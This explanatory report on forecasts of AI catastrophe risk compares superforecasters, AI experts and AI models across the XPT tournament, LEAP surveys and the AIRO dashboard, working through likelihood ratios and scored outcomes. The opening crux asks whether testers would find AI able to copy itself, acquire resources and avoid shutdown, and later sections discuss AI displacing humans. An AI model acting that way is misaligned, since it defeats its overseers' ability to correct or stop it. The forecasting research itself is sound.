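The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, identified by pseudonyms.

1. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael, who is concerned, puts it at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 percentage points apart.
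2. If the answer is yes, Yael's figure rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes, which widens the gap to about 30 points.
3. If the answer is no, Yael's figure falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points.
4. Blake gives a yes a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. Combining the two gives about 22%.

Weighting the two gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. The report's own measure uses a logarithmic scale and gives a reduction of about 5%, or 1.2 points.

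The effect was this small partly because a consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give herself at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. The median sceptic would have risen to 1% if METR found these abilities, but gave only a 1% chance that METR would find them.

One of the most informative questions for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned group, whether leading AI alignment researchers would. Relying on trusted colleagues in this way may be sensible, since one who changes position has probably learned something. It also helps explain why arguments from the other side had so little effect.

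### What each side expected after 2100

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median year of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. These dates don't measure danger directly, because a world in which people willingly deferred to good AI advisers might also count as displacement.

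The sceptics' median probability for a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group put most of its risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. The figures come from only 22 people, and nobody has a record of accuracy over such a span. Still, 30% spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.036% a year, close to the yearly risk of AI catastrophe that the XPT superforecasters' medians imply for this century.

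## What have outcomes and newer forecasts shown since 2022?

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years earlier than either group in the XPT expected. The tournament had 172 questions by the organisers' count, and 38 of them, including the Olympiad question, had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in mid-2025.

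Three of the other questions were about standard tests of AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
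| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the experts' forecasts divided by its probability under the superforecasters'. Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' forecasts of AI progress should trust the experts' 3.7 times as much after the Olympiad result alone. The four results together are much weaker evidence than the product of their ratios, which is about 65. They are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them.

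Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI scores may partly reflect a habit of expecting fast change, as well as knowledge of AI.

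Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did no better than extending the trend.

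The more accurate participants were about as worried about the risks by 2100 as the rest. Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 to expect a muddled result. The organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that both groups had made similar short-run forecasts, so neither could turn out much more accurate than the other.

### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

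The XPT forecasters finished before ChatGPT appeared, so they could not take it into account. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made after its release, mostly from the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a small amount.

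Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that the institute began in June 2025. Todd joined the panel that August and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists gave lower figures. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

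Forecasters' largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how test scores grow. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, the same rate of progress takes it to 8% the next year, and someone who expects another two points each year will soon be making forecasts that are far too low.

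Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so fast progress suits that argument. But the scores and revenues are public, and Todd also reports failures, including an estimate of only 7% that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. This somewhat supports the XPT sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly, although the technology changed quickly.

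### What follows for the risk

Several of the low forecasts in the XPT relied on AI progress being slow. Teams argued that scaling would stall without another breakthrough, or that recent progress was hype. Those arguments are much weaker now, and anyone who relied on them should raise their probability of catastrophe, or at least expect the danger sooner.

It is unclear how much higher the probability should be. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters had put human extinction by 2100 at only 1%. Their other arguments were about whether a capable AI would want to kill people and could reach nearly all of them, and an AI's gold medal in mathematics is not evidence on either question.

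The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 is almost no evidence about which group's forecasts were better. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.01% and the AI experts' was 0.35%, so both groups thought the date would very likely pass without one.

1. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.99%, and the experts gave it 99.65%.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.9999 ÷ 0.9965, or 1.0034 in the superforecasters' favour.
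3. Someone who gave each forecast a 50% chance of being the right one should now give the superforecasters' 1.0034 ÷ 2.0034, or 50.09%.

About half of that period has passed, so the evidence so far is weaker still. Even if humanity reached 2100 without an AI catastrophe, the ratio would be only 1.11 (0.9787 ÷ 0.88), and the 50% would become 52.7%. But a catastrophe before the end of 2030 would favour the experts by 35 to 1.

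More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, and some will show a little more clearly which group was more accurate. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome 9 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did.

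### Which group deserves more weight?

Karger declined to choose between the superforecasters and the AI experts when Rodriguez and Harris asked. The superforecasters have a record of accuracy, although over short periods and mostly in ordinary times. If AI is changing the world quickly, the people closest to it may understand things that such a record doesn't measure. Averaging the two groups' forecasts assumes that the truth lies between them, and Karger doesn't think anyone knows that.

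Both groups' forecasts could be too high, because researchers know very little about how well people forecast rare events. In the survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was at first 2%, between the two groups' figures. The organisers then showed the same people the true odds of eight or ten unlikely events, and the median fell to one in 30 million. But when the organisers later removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that the risk was very small, so one in 30 million isn't clearly a better estimate than 2%.

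Karger advises testing a decision with both groups' forecasts. For example, a measure might cost $10 billion and cut the risk of AI catastrophe this century by a tenth. If a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, the measure would save about 1.7 million expected lives using the superforecasters' 2.13%, or 9.6 million using the experts' 12%. The cost per life would be roughly $5,900 or $1,000, which is cheap either way, so there would be no need to decide which group to trust. If the measure cost a thousand times as much, the cost per life would be $5.9 million or $1 million, and the decision might depend on which group was right. Karger thinks people in that position should admit they are uncertain.

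The 2025 results are a reason to lean towards the experts on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to prefer them on how many people it would kill.

### What experts said in 2026

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe again. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" would kill over a tenth of humanity, the XPT's threshold, within five years. They also gave estimates for two scenarios of progress up to 2030, a slow one that leaves AI as a capable assistant and a rapid one that produces AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The overall medians in the first row come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

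| LEAP experts' median, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The XPT's AI experts had given 5% by 2050, but the two surveys asked different people, so LEAP's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. The XPT's figure came from about 30 AI specialists, recruited in a way that may have favoured people who were worried. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry. In a hypothetical example, five specialists put the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 20%, so their median is 5%. If four economists join them and say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the median of all nine is 2%, without anyone having changed an answer.

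*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first LEAP surveys. XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours and debated in teams. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in their private first forecasts to 3% by the end. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the gap in percentage points roughly halved, though the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger could not tell whether argument or outside news had caused the change.

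For the period to 2030, the LEAP experts' forecast implies a somewhat higher risk per year than the older XPT forecast. The LEAP experts put the risk at 0.3% over about four and a half years, while the XPT experts put it at 0.35% over more than eight.

The rapid-progress figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times the slow-progress ones, but this doesn't mean that speeding AI up would multiply the danger by five. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes a conditional forecast, which concerns the world in which something happens, from a causal one, which concerns the difference it makes. A world with rapid progress might also have an arms race or weak regulation, which could account for some of the extra risk. However, both the more and the less worried panellists gave a causal reason, writing that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt.

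The institute's summaries of the wave give median forecasts for catastrophe only for the experts, so it is unclear whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has closed. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller-scale harm. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. If such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters both thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Some panellists expected warning events like these to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

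### Have the same people changed their minds?

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, is a fairer test of how opinions changed, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question they had also answered nine months earlier. The question asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, and 11% lowered theirs by more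 than a full level.

Forecasters in the same wave also predicted when AGI would arrive, using a more detailed definition than the XPT's. To count as AGI, a commercial system would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

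Multiplying the 80% by one half gives the superforecasters roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In the XPT's closing survey, superforecasters gave 13% by 2070. The comparison is rough because the people and the definitions of AGI differ, but the newer probability is about three times as high for a date 23 years earlier, and the change in definition is unlikely to explain all of that. The superforecasters also no longer expect AGI later than the experts do.

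### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as well, on a weekly updated dashboard called *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale. At launch, the institute took the median of the forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

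For a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity with AI as the proximate cause, the Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians from 10 September:

- 0.01% within twelve months
- 0.47% by 2030
- 6% by 2050
- 12.3% by 2100

The figures for 2050 and 2100 are well above those of the LEAP experts and close to the 5% and 12% given by the XPT's AI experts. This resemblance may arise because models that search the web can find the XPT's results and commentary on them. The agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

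The models also disagreed more than the median suggests. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, the highest of the four. Since the median was 6%, the other two must each have given at least 4.5%, so only Opus 5 was close to the LEAP experts' 2%. With only four models, replacing one or two could change the median considerably.

The case for taking such forecasts seriously depends on accuracy over short periods. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting. But the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the institute has had to extrapolate from them. The leading system was also specialised, and Alexander puts general models like those in AIRO about six months behind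 such systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more recent contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be significant. None of this tests a forecast for 2050, and the XPT participants' results suggest that skill over a year or two may reveal little about views of the distant future.

AIRO also asks each model how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. When the models assumed that AI capability in six months would be at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Alexander, after talking to people at the institute, writes that about a year ago AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones, and that the experts there still consider the models worse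 than top superforecasters.

Both human and AI forecasters are also weak at predicting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, not long before OpenAI announced a solution to one. The models in AIRO give a higher figure for 2030 when they assume faster progress, so their figure may be too low if they are still underestimating AI.
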